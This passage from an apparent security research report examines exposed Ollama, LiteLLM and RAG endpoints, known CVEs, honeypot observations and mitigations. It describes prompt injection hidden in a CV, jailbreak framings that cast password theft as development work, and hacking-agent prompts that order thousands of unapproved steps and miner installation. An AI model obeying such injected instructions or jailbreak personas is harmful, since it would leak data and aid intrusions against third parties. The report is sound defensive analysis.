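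Ollama has also begun to run some tools itself. Code documentation on pkg.go.dev describes an experimental mode in its command-line program that can use tools, with the user approving each use unless they have turned approvals off. This mode runs in the command-line program, so a stranger's request to the server doesn't start it. In February, Ollama's *Subagents and web search in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Ollama now also handles web searches itself for programs that use Anthropic's request format. SentinelLABS finished its scan before this change, and a web search doesn't give anyone access to the owner's files.

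### When an open endpoint can reveal internal documents

SentinelLABS says exposed retrieval systems let a stranger reach internal data directly with a prompt. Whether a stranger can do this depends on which program is exposed.

A retrieval system normally uses two models. An embedding model turns each passage of the company's documents into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The application stores these lists in a database. When someone asks a question, the application converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and pastes them into the prompt for a second model, which writes the answer.

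Ollama can run both models, but another program stores and searches the documents, so a stranger who can reach only Ollama can't search them. If the stranger asks for a summary of the project roadmap, one of SentinelLABS' examples, the model won't have the roadmap and will probably invent one or reply that it doesn't have one.

The stranger could get a real answer if the retrieval application were itself open to the internet without a login. An owner might also have pasted internal information into a model's system prompt, which Ollama can show to anyone who asks for the model's details. A model fine-tuned on a company's own documents may sometimes repeat parts of them.

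SentinelLABS saw chat models and embedding models together on some hosts and took this as a sign of retrieval systems, but it didn't publish a count. Cornelißen reports that Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open servers in its November scan, or about 2,150, and suspects that many of them are connected to internal documents. The suspicion is reasonable because retrieval is the main use for such models. But some of the servers' owners may be searching their own notes, and a database can be behind a firewall even when the Ollama port is open. Nobody has counted how many of these servers would let a stranger retrieve documents.

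The best-documented break-in to a retrieval system involved RAGFlow, a program for building such systems. Microsoft (2026) found that intruders had altered RAGFlow to copy the keys to paid AI services whenever someone entered them. Microsoft does not describe any theft of documents, although RAGFlow exists to process them. The intruders apparently found the keys more valuable or easier to sell.

SentinelLABS discusses exposed documents under the heading of prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions that its owner didn't intend. But an open system doesn't check who is asking, so someone can get an answer with an ordinary question, without injecting anything.

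Prompt injection matters more when the attacker can't talk to the model directly. For example, a job applicant could hide instructions in a CV telling the model to email the other applicants' details to an outside address. When the company's software gives the CV to the model, the model may treat the hidden text as a command. The details leave the company only if the software can send email and nobody checks the message first. This attack works just as well if the company's Ollama server is closed to the internet, or if the company uses a paid model, because the instructions arrive inside the document.

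eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoys for 90 days that imitated chat interfaces, tool servers and other programs that people connect to models. Attackers tried "blind" prompt injection on these decoys, in which the sender usually can't see the model's answer and hopes for an effect elsewhere. The attempts show that attackers look for the connected software, but not how often they succeed on real systems.

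### Disguising traffic as a household's

If a criminal uses the model on a hijacked home computer to write a thousand fake product reviews, then posts them from another machine, the review site receives that machine's address, not the home computer's. SentinelLABS' "identity laundering" works only if the home computer itself contacts the review site.

The forced download requests that GreyNoise recorded show that strangers can, to some extent, make an open Ollama server contact an address of their choice. But the server then sends the same kind of request for a model file that it would send to a model library. Strangers can't use that request to log in to a website, fill in a form or post a review, so it is of very little use as a disguise.

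Ollama's web search doesn't help a hijacker much either. According to Ollama's *Web search*, both searches and page fetches go to ollama.com, using a key tied to an account. The website would presumably see an address belonging to Ollama's service, and Ollama could close the account.

The disguise could work if the owner had given a model a tool that controls a web browser, and if a stranger could reach the application that runs the tool or put instructions in something the model reads. The malicious image in SentinelLABS' example could carry such instructions, but SentinelLABS didn't report how many hosts had both an image-reading model and the "tools" label. *Silent Brothers* doesn't describe anyone doing this.

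An attacker with full control of a home computer could pass traffic through it to disguise where it comes from. Any infected computer or router can do the same job, whether or not it runs a model, and criminals can already rent household connections from proxy services. Identity laundering through open Ollama servers is therefore technically possible but awkward.

### Software flaws that give an attacker more

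The table lists two flaws in Ollama and two in LiteLLM, a separate program that passes requests from applications to AI models. CVE numbers are identifiers from a public catalogue of flaws. The version numbers for Probllama come from Cornelißen, those for Bleeding Llama from *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and those for LiteLLM from the security company Brandefense.

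| Flaw | Affected versions | What an attacker can do | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probllama (CVE-2024-37032) | Ollama before 0.1.34 | Write files, and run programs in Docker installations | Ambiguous traces on 55 servers |
| Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482) | Ollama before 0.17.1 | Read parts of the server's memory | None recorded by 4 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 combined with CVE-2026-48710 | LiteLLM 1.74.2 to 1.83.6, with Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier | Run commands without a login | Confirmed attacks |

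Probllama comes closest to what Reuters described, because it let an attacker run programs through an open Ollama port. But few current servers can still have the flaw. Ollama's developers fixed it before they added tool calling in July 2024, so none of the hosts that advertised tools in the 2025 scan should have been vulnerable. The traces on 55 servers are the file paths Rapid7 found in model names in November.

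Bleeding Llama affects much more recent versions but gives an attacker less. A model file lists the size of the data it contains, and Ollama didn't check this against the file's real size. If the listed size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the file's data while compressing the model and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model. An attacker could then have the server upload that model to a registry they controlled. Cyera, which discovered the flaw, says the attack takes three requests and no login.

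INCIBE warns that the leaked memory could include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. A bare Ollama server normally can't reveal documents stored in another program, but Bleeding Llama may expose parts of them. If a retrieval application has recently sent Ollama a passage from an internal report, that passage may still be in memory. The attacker can't choose what leaks, however, and reading memory doesn't give them control of the computer unless the leaked data includes a password for it.

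MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the flaw's official record, lists exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from 4 May 2026, the day INCIBE published its notice and one day before Cyera's advisory, so it provides almost no evidence about what attackers did once they knew about the flaw. The fix makes Ollama compare the stated size with the real one before reading the data.

The evidence for LiteLLM is much stronger. Companies use it as a gateway, so it often holds the keys to several paid AI services and a database of the keys it has issued to staff. One of the two flaws lets a logged-in user run commands on the gateway, and the other can let a stranger bypass the login. Brandefense notes that on 8 June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the first flaw to its list of flaws under active attack.

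Microsoft investigated a break-in at one such gateway and thinks, with high confidence, that the intruders probably got in through its exposed interface. It considers the break-in consistent with this pair of flaws. The intruders read passwords and keys from the gateway's settings, then used one of those passwords to copy more keys from its database. They also installed cryptocurrency mining software and added their own login key so they could return.

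Microsoft's third case, after LiteLLM and RAGFlow, involved Kestra, a program for automating tasks. The intruders probably bypassed its login and created a task that ran their commands. Kestra runs tasks by design, so they didn't need to manipulate a model. From there they could read the settings of other containers on the same machine. Such settings often include passwords.

Microsoft describes three investigations and doesn't estimate how many other companies intruders have attacked in the same ways. None of the three programs is Ollama, so a computer that runs only Ollama doesn't have their flaws. But someone who connects Ollama to a gateway or an automation program has to secure that software too, and it may be a far more valuable target than the model.

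Attackers can get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz tried an example administrator key on 3,074 exposed gateways, and 294 accepted it. In Wiz's tests, that access revealed keys for AI services and could be used to gain cloud permissions.

### Whether thousands of hosts could fail together

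SentinelLABS' warning that one flaw could affect many hosts rests largely on how common the Q4_K_M format is. But people use that format for Llama, Qwen and many other models, which have different weights and often split text into tokens differently. A token sequence that makes one Llama model malfunction may do nothing to a Qwen model in the same format. The effects of such a flaw would also be limited. It might make a model write nonsense or answer requests it would normally refuse, but a stranger on an open server can already load a model that doesn't refuse such requests. The same malicious prompt could do more harm in applications that let the model use tools, though those applications differ far more from one another than the models do.

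The software that reads the format is a bigger concern, because a bug there can expose the computer's memory or files. Bleeding Llama was a bug of this kind, and the attacker supplied the faulty model file, so it didn't matter which models the owner had installed. Every host in the 2025 scan was probably vulnerable, since Cyera lists all versions before 0.17.1 as affected and 0.17.1 did not yet exist.

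An attacker could also have reached most of these hosts quickly. Attacking the 16,059 endpoints that Xu and colleagues found on one day would take about 48,000 requests, three for each endpoint, and MITRE's record classes the attack as automatable. SentinelLABS is therefore right that thousands of hosts could fail together, but the main reason is that they all run Ollama, so replacing half the models with ones in other formats would not have prevented Bleeding Llama.

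A shared program can also spread an attack through its updates. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker published a version of LiteLLM in October 2026 that stole passwords and keys. It was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though some may have been repeat downloads. Within about four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. The attack didn't depend on which models people ran, and it could reach computers with no open ports.

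## What intruders were caught doing with open endpoints in 2026

The most serious intruders that researchers caught on open model servers in 2026 wanted a free model to run hacking software. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners or wanted help with code and fiction. None of the published cases shows a successful attack on an outside victim through a hijacked model, or anyone producing spam, phishing messages or disinformation, although one visitor came fairly close to propaganda.

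### Why decoys record so much

A model server doesn't carry context from one request to the next, so a hacking program that uses a model to plan a break-in has to resend its instructions, its list of tools and the history of the attack at every step. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents (programs that let a model decide what to do next), points out that each request therefore contains the whole agent. The request also arrives in plain text, because the model has to process it. Whoever runs a decoy server can learn how the program works, and sometimes whom it is meant to attack, without access to the intruder's computer.

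The decoy doesn't capture the attack itself. The hacking tools run on the intruder's side, and most decoys have no real model to choose the next step, so the record usually ends with a plan.

### Three operators on Zenity's decoys

On 20 March 2026 someone sent a decoy Ollama server a 140,000-character prompt containing the full instructions for Strix, a well-known agent that tests websites for security flaws. The instructions told the model to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission and to keep the agent's name out of its traffic. The sender then named a target, an established French auction site, and repeatedly told the agent to try again. Zenity Labs thinks this means a person was steering the attack as it ran. It says its sensors blocked the attempt before it finished.

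Security testers use Strix legitimately, and the prompt claimed that the sender had authorisation. That claim is very weak evidence, because Zenity Labs lists it among the agent's stock phrases, so an intruder using Strix would send it as well as a hired tester. But a tester with a contract would be unlikely to send a client's details to a stranger's server. Blocking one request wouldn't have stopped the sender from moving to another open server, and nobody has reported what happened to the auction site afterwards.

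The other two operators did not get as far. On 19 March, one of them checked which models an Ollama decoy had, then connected a desktop chat program and sent the decoy the tools of HexStrike AI, a free package that lets a model operate more than 150 hacking programs. These covered websites, networks and cloud accounts, but the operator never named a target. Zenity Labs describes this as setup and testing, with the attack "staged but not yet run".

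The third operator, also on 19 March, pointed OpenAI's coding agent Codex at a decoy LiteLLM gateway that accepted a placeholder key. Over 18 requests, the operator replaced the agent's normal instructions with a persona that was forbidden to give ethical warnings and was meant to take apart the code of websites, including the parts that check logins. The operator sent it only test messages such as "hello". The instructions also described the target as a practice machine in a hacking contest, which could have been true or an excuse to get past the model's refusals.

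Codex sends some information about the user's project with each request, which revealed the operator's account name on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The project was ordinary web development. Zenity Labs traced the account to an anonymous user with several projects. The operator seems more like a programmer trying to save money than a criminal gang.

Zenity Labs argues that the three addresses deserve more scrutiny because security databases hadn't flagged them as malicious. A clean record could mean that an attacker had escaped notice, but people with no history of attacks would also be expected to have one.

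### What a hacking agent saves

The length of the Strix prompt allows a rough estimate of how much money someone running a hacking agent saves by hijacking a model. The prompt was 35,000 tokens long, at about four characters per token. Resending a prompt of that length for 2,000 steps would use 70 million input tokens, which would cost $3.50 at the lowest price for Llama 3.1 8B and $280 at Google's December price for Gemini 4. The actual cost could be higher, because the history grows with each step, or lower, because many companies discount repeated text.

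The saving is therefore still tiny for anyone using the small models that most open servers host. It becomes worthwhile when the endpoint leads to a commercial model, as a LiteLLM gateway often does. The people who used the Ollama decoys probably cared more about anonymity than about saving money.

### A break-in tool under construction

The intruder Sysdig watched in June used a model for much longer. Their first session began on 12 June and lasted about eight and a half hours. Two days later the same program connected again for three sessions totalling about six and a half hours. Clark attributes all four sessions to one person because the program, the practice targets and the type of connection (home internet in India) were the same.

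The program divided a break-in into stages and sent the model a separate instruction for each. The model first identified a target's software from the text it sends to visitors, then matched it to known flaws and wrote a test attack. In later stages, the model picked which files to read, searched them for passwords and chose commands that would give the intruder more control of the machine. The password search was the most used stage, with well over a hundred requests. Another instruction told the model to carry out the whole sequence until it could run commands on the target.

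The intruder was still writing the program. On the first day they added some stages and rewrote others, sending each version dozens of times before replacing it. In one version the model could only propose attacks, and an ordinary program checked whether they had worked.

This design suits the small models on open servers because each request is for one narrow job in a fixed format. Even a model that is usually wrong can be useful if a program automatically discards its failures. The intruder requested at least seven models. Three were commercial models that an ordinary Ollama server wouldn't have, which suggests the intruder wrote the program for paid services and then switched it to a free one. Three others had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed, appeared only in the first probes. The intruder may have hoped for a large model and settled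 for small ones, though Clark doesn't say which models answered or how well.

Every target was on a private network. The intruder had invented some of the websites for practice, and the addresses on the second day matched those of HackTheBox, a service where people can legally practice breaking into computers. Clark calls the intention "still unclear" and accepts that the program could have legitimate uses.

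Even so, this is the best evidence that a hijacked model did sustained work for an intruder. Someone who got nothing useful back would be unlikely to have spent 15 hours refining a program around the answers. The server may have been a decoy, since Clark describes it only as one that Sysdig could observe.

In May, Sysdig had documented a real intrusion in which an attacker's agent went from a single software flaw to an internal database in four moves. Sysdig couldn't see where the agent's model ran. The attacker could have been using a hijacked server, a paid account or their own computer. Clark writes that the June case "closes a loop" between the theft of computing power and automated attacks. It closes only part of the loop, because the model was visible in June but the attack had no victim.

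### The agent that Symantec captured

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes the most openly criminal case. Symantec's researchers ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and in the summer of 2026 it received an agent's complete instructions. By the time Symantec reported the case on 21 October, the decoy had received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. According to Markovic, most requests were checks for available models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files.

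The agent had about 74 tools that could scan the internet for targets, exploit flaws in common web software, copy databases, collect passwords and control a botnet (a group of infected computers). Its orders were to infect machines, install cryptocurrency miners and reinfect any machines that their owners had cleaned. It could take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval.

A legitimate tester would have no reason to give an instruction to install miners on strangers' computers, so the intent here is much less doubtful than in the Zenity and Sysdig cases. But the decoy ran none of the tools, and neither press account describes a victim. The evidence shows that hackers tried to hijack a decoy and planned to launch cyberattacks, which falls short of the claim in Markovic's headline that hackers hijack exposed models to launch them.

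The operators seem to have hoped for a commercial model. Markovic reports that their instructions included a long attempt to talk such a model out of refusing, by presenting password theft as normal software development and by casting the model as a companion who would betray the operator by refusing. This is unnecessary with an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. The price of tokens may explain the choice. With prompts as long as the Strix one, 100,000 steps would take 3.5 billion tokens, costing $175 with the small Llama and $14,000 with Gemini 4.

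A day later, someone using a different address asked the decoy's model to decode a scrambled command. The command was a script that would install XMRig, which mines the cryptocurrency Monero, then hide the miner and erase logs. Its author seems to have written it for camera servers. So the model was meant to help infect other people's machines rather than mine cryptocurrency itself.

Poireault reports that Symantec's researchers said none of the techniques was new. They were more worried that combining them lets an unskilled person give a model a goal and leave it to work. That is plausible, but a decoy without a model can't show whether the agent would have succeeded. An agent that has to complete thousands of steps on a series of unreliable open servers could fail in many ways its instructions don't anticipate.

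### Intruders who wanted the computer as well

Other visitors have tried to run a miner on the model server itself. Akamai describes requests to Ollama's function for creating models that contained instructions for the AI to download and run an installer. The installer delivered a backdoor that could also install a miner. Elzer and colleagues' decoys received similar mining scripts through the same function in the summer of 2026. A bare Ollama server would store such text as part of a model instead of running it. The attackers may have misunderstood what Ollama does, a mistake that wastes little effort when a script makes the attempts.

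On 19 October 2026, the security company Sekoia reported on an intruder in a decoy it ran to imitate Flowise, a program that connects models to company databases, passwords and other software. The intruder stole the passwords stored on the decoy, then tried to turn its AI agent into a hacking assistant by giving it real-world reconnaissance to analyse. The case resembles the LiteLLM and RAGFlow cases that Microsoft investigated more than the hijacking of a bare model, because the passwords were worth stealing whether or not the assistant worked well.

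### What most uninvited visitors ask for

These cases are a tiny part of the activity that decoys record. The study by Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark gives the most detailed breakdown of the rest. Their four decoys, two on rented cloud servers and two on a university network, received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses over 84 days. About 79% of the requests were only for information about the server and its models. The table combines the two functions that generate text.

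| Type of prompt | Requests |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 |
| Other, such as random letters or "ping" | 7,186 |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,687 |
| Questions about the model or the computer | 4,148 |
| Greetings | 2,988 |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 |
| Spelling a word backwards | 1,536 |
| Empty messages | 182 |
| Remembering a word from earlier in the conversation | 144 |
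| Attempts to see earlier messages | 138 |
| Coding | 51 |
| Taking on an assistant's role | 29 |
| Harmful requests | 19 |

The sums, greetings, repeated words and other obvious tests make up almost nine in ten of these prompts. Most of the 2,008 requests for knowledge or creative writing were probably tests too. They consisted of at most 48 different prompts, one of which asked for the capital of France, and people who wanted a free chatbot would have asked more varied questions.

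In January, Stevens (2026) offered an explanation for such questions in *How many states are there in the United States?*, named after one that appeared repeatedly in the logs of his own decoy. He thought the senders were looking for open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." If he is right, the senders intend to return with real work or sell lists of working servers to others, though researchers could also have sent many of the questions.

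According to Lenhard, 5.8% of requests to Vectoral's decoys in the autumn were tests or prompts for a model, about 24,800 requests from 630 addresses. The client that sent the same arithmetic message 6,408 times could account for a quarter of them. Only about 30 addresses tried to override a model's rules or extract its instructions. Lenhard found just one attempt that was clearly meant for hacking, and concluded that there was "nothing groundbreaking" in the data overall.

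Visitors to the more convincing Raspberry Pi decoy made more varied requests. The decoy appeared to offer a 30-billion-parameter coding model with its refusals removed, along with document databases and a tool for fetching passwords. According to Kaspersky's summary of the experiment, Shodan found the machine within three hours, and an hour later visitors began checking what it could do. It handled more than 113,000 requests in a month, about 26,000 of them aimed at AI software.

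There were 175 hijacking attempts in the last week, about 25 a day. Besides the microprocessor manual, the erotic novel and the posts about software flaws, one visitor tried to reach Anthropic's models through the machine. The posts might have been useful to a hacker, but also to anyone who follows security news. The novelist may have wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, or just a free one.

The experiment recorded no attempts to run programs on the machine or take control of it. Kaspersky finds this surprising and suspects gaps in the logging. The suspicion is reasonable, because other decoys imitating Ollama recorded such attempts in the same year. The list of what visitors wanted may therefore be incomplete.

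### Users who may not have known

Some people using hijacked servers may not be intruders. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone had added a decoy to a service offering "free" models. A real programmer's coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it the session history, the contents of folders and a list of the tools on the programmer's computer.

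The programmer may have thought the service was legitimate. They were in more danger than the server's owner would have been, because whoever controls a model can read everything an agent sends and can reply with harmful instructions for the agent to carry out. Lenhard makes the same point about visitors who tried to replace the models on Vectoral's decoys.

Pillar's account of silver.inc did not include an example of a customer's request reaching a hijacked server. This case provides a very similar example, though the service was free and no evidence connects it to silver.inc. It shows that people pass open endpoints on to others, and that at least one recipient used the endpoint for ordinary programming.

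Elzer and colleagues also found 172 requests that told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both much more capable than the models on a typical open server. This is a further hint of resale, because a seller passing off a small model as a better one would need such an instruction. The researchers classify these requests as attempts to manipulate the model, and they could also have been tests of whether it follows instructions.

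### The nearest thing to propaganda

The Danish decoys received five requests to create a model called Drakonchik ("little dragon" in Russian). At least one version was to present itself as an AI with a soul and recruit students and researchers for a supposed international AI institute. The instructions mentioned upcoming elections and an army call-up, and told the model to work its message into conversations naturally. Elzer and colleagues describe this as an attempt to embed recruitment propaganda.

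It isn't clear who would have read it. If the visitor had connected the model to a social media account or website, Drakonchik could have talked to strangers at the server owner's expense, which would be close to the disinformation scenario in the January warning. But nobody later sent the decoys a prompt for a model of that name, so the attempt stopped at setting up the persona. The text could just as well be one person's role-play project. It also differs from CopyCop's mass production of articles, because the model would have had to hold a conversation with each recruit.

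### Why nobody has caught a phishing writer

The published cases fit Reuters' mention of hacking much better than they fit the three uses in the headlines. Some of that difference probably reflects what intruders actually do, since hijacking helps someone running a hacking agent far more than it helps a spammer.

But decoys are also much better at exposing hackers than fraudsters. The 140,000-character Strix prompt stated the agent's purpose and named the target. A one-sentence request for a polite message about a missed delivery could come from a fraudster or a courier company. The decoy would not record a list of victims, because another program adds the addresses later. Anyone searching the logs for suspicious words would probably miss the request.

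Publication adds to this bias. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts across its decoys, and Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* mentions tens of thousands of simple checks between February and June. Zenity described three operators in detail because they were unusual. A request for 50 fake delivery notices would have been less interesting to publish, and most of the companies that run these decoys sell protection against hacking. The Danish study is less open to this objection because the researchers classified every prompt and published the data. They also looked for visitors using the decoys to attack third parties and found none.

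Even if none of its prompts was for a phishing message, that study can't rule out a fair amount of phishing. The four decoys ran for 84 days each, or 336 days in total. If every open server received one phishing job every 112 days on average, there would still be about a 5% chance that the decoys received none. At that rate, the 1,500 servers that responded to Censys in September 2025 would together receive about 13 new phishing jobs a day, each of which could produce thousands of messages.

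This calculation assumes that the decoys were as attractive as real servers, but their stock answers would have put off a fraudster who asked for a sample email. Visitors are also getting better at spotting decoys. Kaspersky notes that by the third week of the Raspberry Pi experiment, a scanning program had begun using simple abstract questions to tell a live model from saved answers. The true limit is therefore higher than 13 a day, but nobody can estimate how much higher from these data.

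A decoy running a real model would keep such intruders engaged longer, but its operator would have to decide whether to let the model finish the phishing emails.

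## Securing open endpoints and who is responsible for them

The owner of an open Ollama server can usually end the hijacking by changing one setting. Ollama's developers, hosting companies and the laboratories that train the models can mostly only make owners more likely to do so.

### What owners can do

Owners first have to find out whether their server is open. Cornelißen suggests requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's hotspot. If a list comes back, even an empty one, strangers can use the server. If the request times out, the owner still has to check other ports, IPv6 addresses, tunnels and any rented server that a colleague set up for a quick test. A server can be open even if nobody changed a setting, because other software can expose Ollama, as NVIDIA's NemoClaw did.

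| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | Strangers connecting to the server | Other software on the machine that passes requests on |
| A VPN, or a web server that requires a login | Listing models and sending prompts without a password | Someone with a stolen password |
| Limiting outgoing connections | Forced downloads from a stranger's registry | Prompts to models already installed |
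| Turning off Ollama's cloud features | Use of the owner's Ollama account for cloud models | Use of local models |
| Updating Ollama | Attacks through known flaws | Ordinary requests from strangers |
| Checking the model list | Nothing, but it can reveal past visitors | Visitors who left no entry or deleted it |

Only the first two measures keep a spammer from using the owner's models to write text. Limiting outgoing connections stops the forced downloads that GreyNoise recorded and the upload of leaked memory in the Bleeding Llama attack, but it doesn't stop the spammer, because the model's answer travels back over the connection the spammer opened.

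Updating closes flaws like that one, but many owners are slow to do it. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers it identified still ran versions with the Probllama flaw in February 2026, well over a year after the fix. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Macs and Windows machines, but on Linux it tells owners to rerun the installation script, which is easy to forget on a rented server.

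Blocking the port in the Linux firewall tool ufw doesn't work if Docker has published it. According to Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls*, Docker's own rules redirect requests for that port to the container. Linux then treats them as traffic to forward, not as traffic for the machine itself, so they never reach the rules that ufw manages.

The simplest fix is to publish the port only on 127.0.0.1. Cornelißen adds that in Docker versions before 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way. Owners who need to allow particular addresses can write their own rules in a list called DOCKER-USER, which Docker processes before its own forwarding rules. Switching off Docker's firewall rules altogether is likely to break the containers' network connections.

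An owner who finds an unfamiliar model should not start it. According to Cornelißen, Rapid7 advises treating a server with an unexplained entry as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting the server, saving the evidence, replacing any passwords and keys it held, and rebuilding it. That is a lot of work if the entry is only a researcher's marker, but without logs the owner usually cannot show that the visitor did nothing else.

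### Ollama's refusal to add a login

Users have been asking Ollama to add a login since October 2023. In September 2024, according to LeakIX, a contributor submitted working code for a password check. Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested "doing this with a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being", meaning a web server, such as Nginx, that checks passwords before passing requests on. A collaborator sounded more final in January 2025, writing that Ollama runs models and outside projects add other functions. In late November 2026, Ollama's documentation still described no way to turn on a login.

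The founder argues that owners need different kinds of login, so Ollama should provide a plain interface and leave the rest to proxies. This argument has some merit, because a company that already has a staff login system won't want a separate password for Ollama, and a proxy can also encrypt traffic and keep logs.

LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers doesn't prove its reply that nobody adds the proxy, because a scan for servers without a login leaves out the owners who added one. Mysterium VPN found a login on 2% of exposed AI endpoints, but that figure also leaves out protected servers, since a server behind a VPN doesn't appear in a scan. LeakIX is more convincing when it says that many users follow a quick-start guide, open the server because they need it on a second machine, and do nothing more. Even users who follow Ollama's Nginx example have to add the login themselves.

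Adding a login to a model server is not especially hard. In December 2023, the developers of llama.cpp, the engine that Ollama uses to run models, accepted a contributor's code for an optional API key (ShadovvBeast, 2023, *Implement optional API Key Authentication for Secure Server-Client Communication*). LocalAI, a similar model server, has accounts and a login page. LeakIX estimates that Ollama would need one new setting and about 20 lines of code.

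An optional key would probably help fewer people than LeakIX hopes, because the owners most likely to set one already know they need protection. But it would make protection more convenient. In the JetBrains support thread *AI Chat Ollama API Key*, a user whose organisation had put a key on its Ollama server couldn't find anywhere to enter it in JetBrains' coding assistant. The answer was that standard Ollama has no such setting. If Ollama had an official key, the makers of other programs could add support for it.

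A stronger option would be for Ollama to refuse requests from other machines until the owner sets a key or deliberately turns the protection off. The database program Redis has had a mode like this since 2016. Ollama would have trouble doing this in Docker, because requests from the owner's computer also reach the container from outside, and it couldn't reliably tell them from a stranger's. It would have to require a key from everyone, which would break many existing installations. Ollama could instead show a prominent warning at start-up without breaking any of them. MicroSec's *Disclosure of Critical Vulnerability in Ollama AI Model Server* (July 2025) criticized Ollama for giving no such warning, and LeakIX did the same in February 2026.

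People who catalogue software flaws disagree about whether Ollama's lack of a login counts as a flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) calls it a critical "authentication bypass" in versions up to 0.12.3, although Ollama has no login to bypass. The version number is also misleading, because an owner could conclude that a later version solves the problem. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-63389* lists no solution or workaround from Ollama. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS, in *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)*, attributes the same problem to how owners set up their servers.

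### Hosting companies, internet providers and national agencies

A hosting company knows which customer rents an address, and can email that customer or block the port. Four companies hosted a third of the open servers that LeakIX found, so a few companies could warn many owners. Censys suspects that many of the open Ollama hosts on Amazon's network are decoys, so some of Amazon's warnings would probably go to security researchers.

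insecurestack holds cloud companies immediately accountable because they advertise servers for running models, with guides and one-click templates, but say little about security. The templates would be a good place to start. A hosting company could make them install Ollama with a login, and the customer wouldn't need to know anything about ports. Nobody has counted how many open servers came from templates, so it is hard to say how much this would achieve.

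SentinelLABS argues that such controls often don't exist for home connections and small rented servers. A security company can't order a household to close a port, but the household's internet provider has a contract with it and can pass on a warning, block the port or, as a last resort, disconnect the customer. The provider has little incentive to act, however, because it would have to pay for the support calls and would gain very little.

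SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as "anonymous", meaning hosts whose type of network it couldn't label. Each host's address still belongs to a network, whose operator may know the customer. An address labelled "telecom" doesn't reveal its owner to an outsider either. The number of unlabelled hosts is therefore a poor guide to how many owners a warning could reach.

A cybersecurity agency can warn people without knowing who they are, because it needs only their IP address. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, says its CERT-Bund team automatically sends reports to the abuse contact registered for each range of addresses and asks internet providers to inform the affected customers.

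Shadowserver, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet every day, does this on a much larger scale. According to its *Network Reporting*, it sends free reports to more than 10,000 subscribers, including 201 national response teams. It has separate reports for open MongoDB, Redis and Elasticsearch databases, but its list of 145 report types did not mention Ollama in July 2026. Its general report on web servers may include some Ollama machines, but it wouldn't tell owners that strangers can use their models. A dedicated Ollama report looks like one of the cheapest improvements available, because Shadowserver already has the scanners and the subscribers.

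National agencies have also published general warnings, as ThaiCERT did about Bleeding Llama in May 2026. These mainly help people who already know they run an exposed server.

No published figures show how many owners of open model servers closed them after a warning. Shadowserver could find out by warning a random half of the owners first and comparing the two groups a month later. Warnings would suit the persistent hosts best. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, who worked on the scan at SentinelLABS, writes in Computer Weekly's *The silent substrate* that these hosts stayed online for four to five months on average. Many of the hosts seen only once would be gone before an email reached the owner.

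### What model developers said, and what they could do

Reuters asked several AI companies about their responsibility for open models, and Carrier Management published the answers. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, said that laboratories aren't responsible for every misuse of a released model but keep "an important duty of care" to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks, and provide tools and guidance to reduce them.

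Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities but pointed to its Llama Protection tools and its guide to responsible use. Tools that screen prompts and answers can make an application safer, but the application's developer has to install them. A stranger who connects directly to the Ollama port behind the application would bypass them.

Microsoft gave the most specific answer. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, said its pre-release tests consider "internet-exposed, self-hosted, and tool-calling scenarios". An example of a test that had changed or delayed a release would be better evidence that the tests matter, but Siva Kumar didn't give one. Even good tests can only lead Microsoft to change a model or hold it back, which wouldn't add a password to servers that other people run.

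Google, Anthropic and Ollama did not respond to questions. Anthropic bears less responsibility, since it keeps its leading models on its own servers. Ollama's silence matters more, because the company could change the software that all the scanned hosts were running.

SentinelLABS calls the underlying problem a "governance inversion". Regulators are used to services that a few companies run centrally. With open-weight models, thousands of people run the servers, while a handful of laboratories decide what the models can do. Bernadett-Shapiro writes that "no one governs the 175,000 endpoints". He concludes that regulation can't reach the hosts, so the remaining option is to influence the models and the standards for deploying them.

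The description is mostly right, but a laboratory has little power over a model after releasing it. If Meta withdrew a version of Llama, the copies people had already downloaded would keep working. Meta could enforce its licence only against users it could identify.

A laboratory could also release a safer model and hope that people switch. Bernadett-Shapiro reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 rose to fourth place within days of its release, so new models spread quickly. But owners seem to keep their old models as well, since SentinelLABS found that the average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of 2025. A hijacker on such a server could choose the older model.

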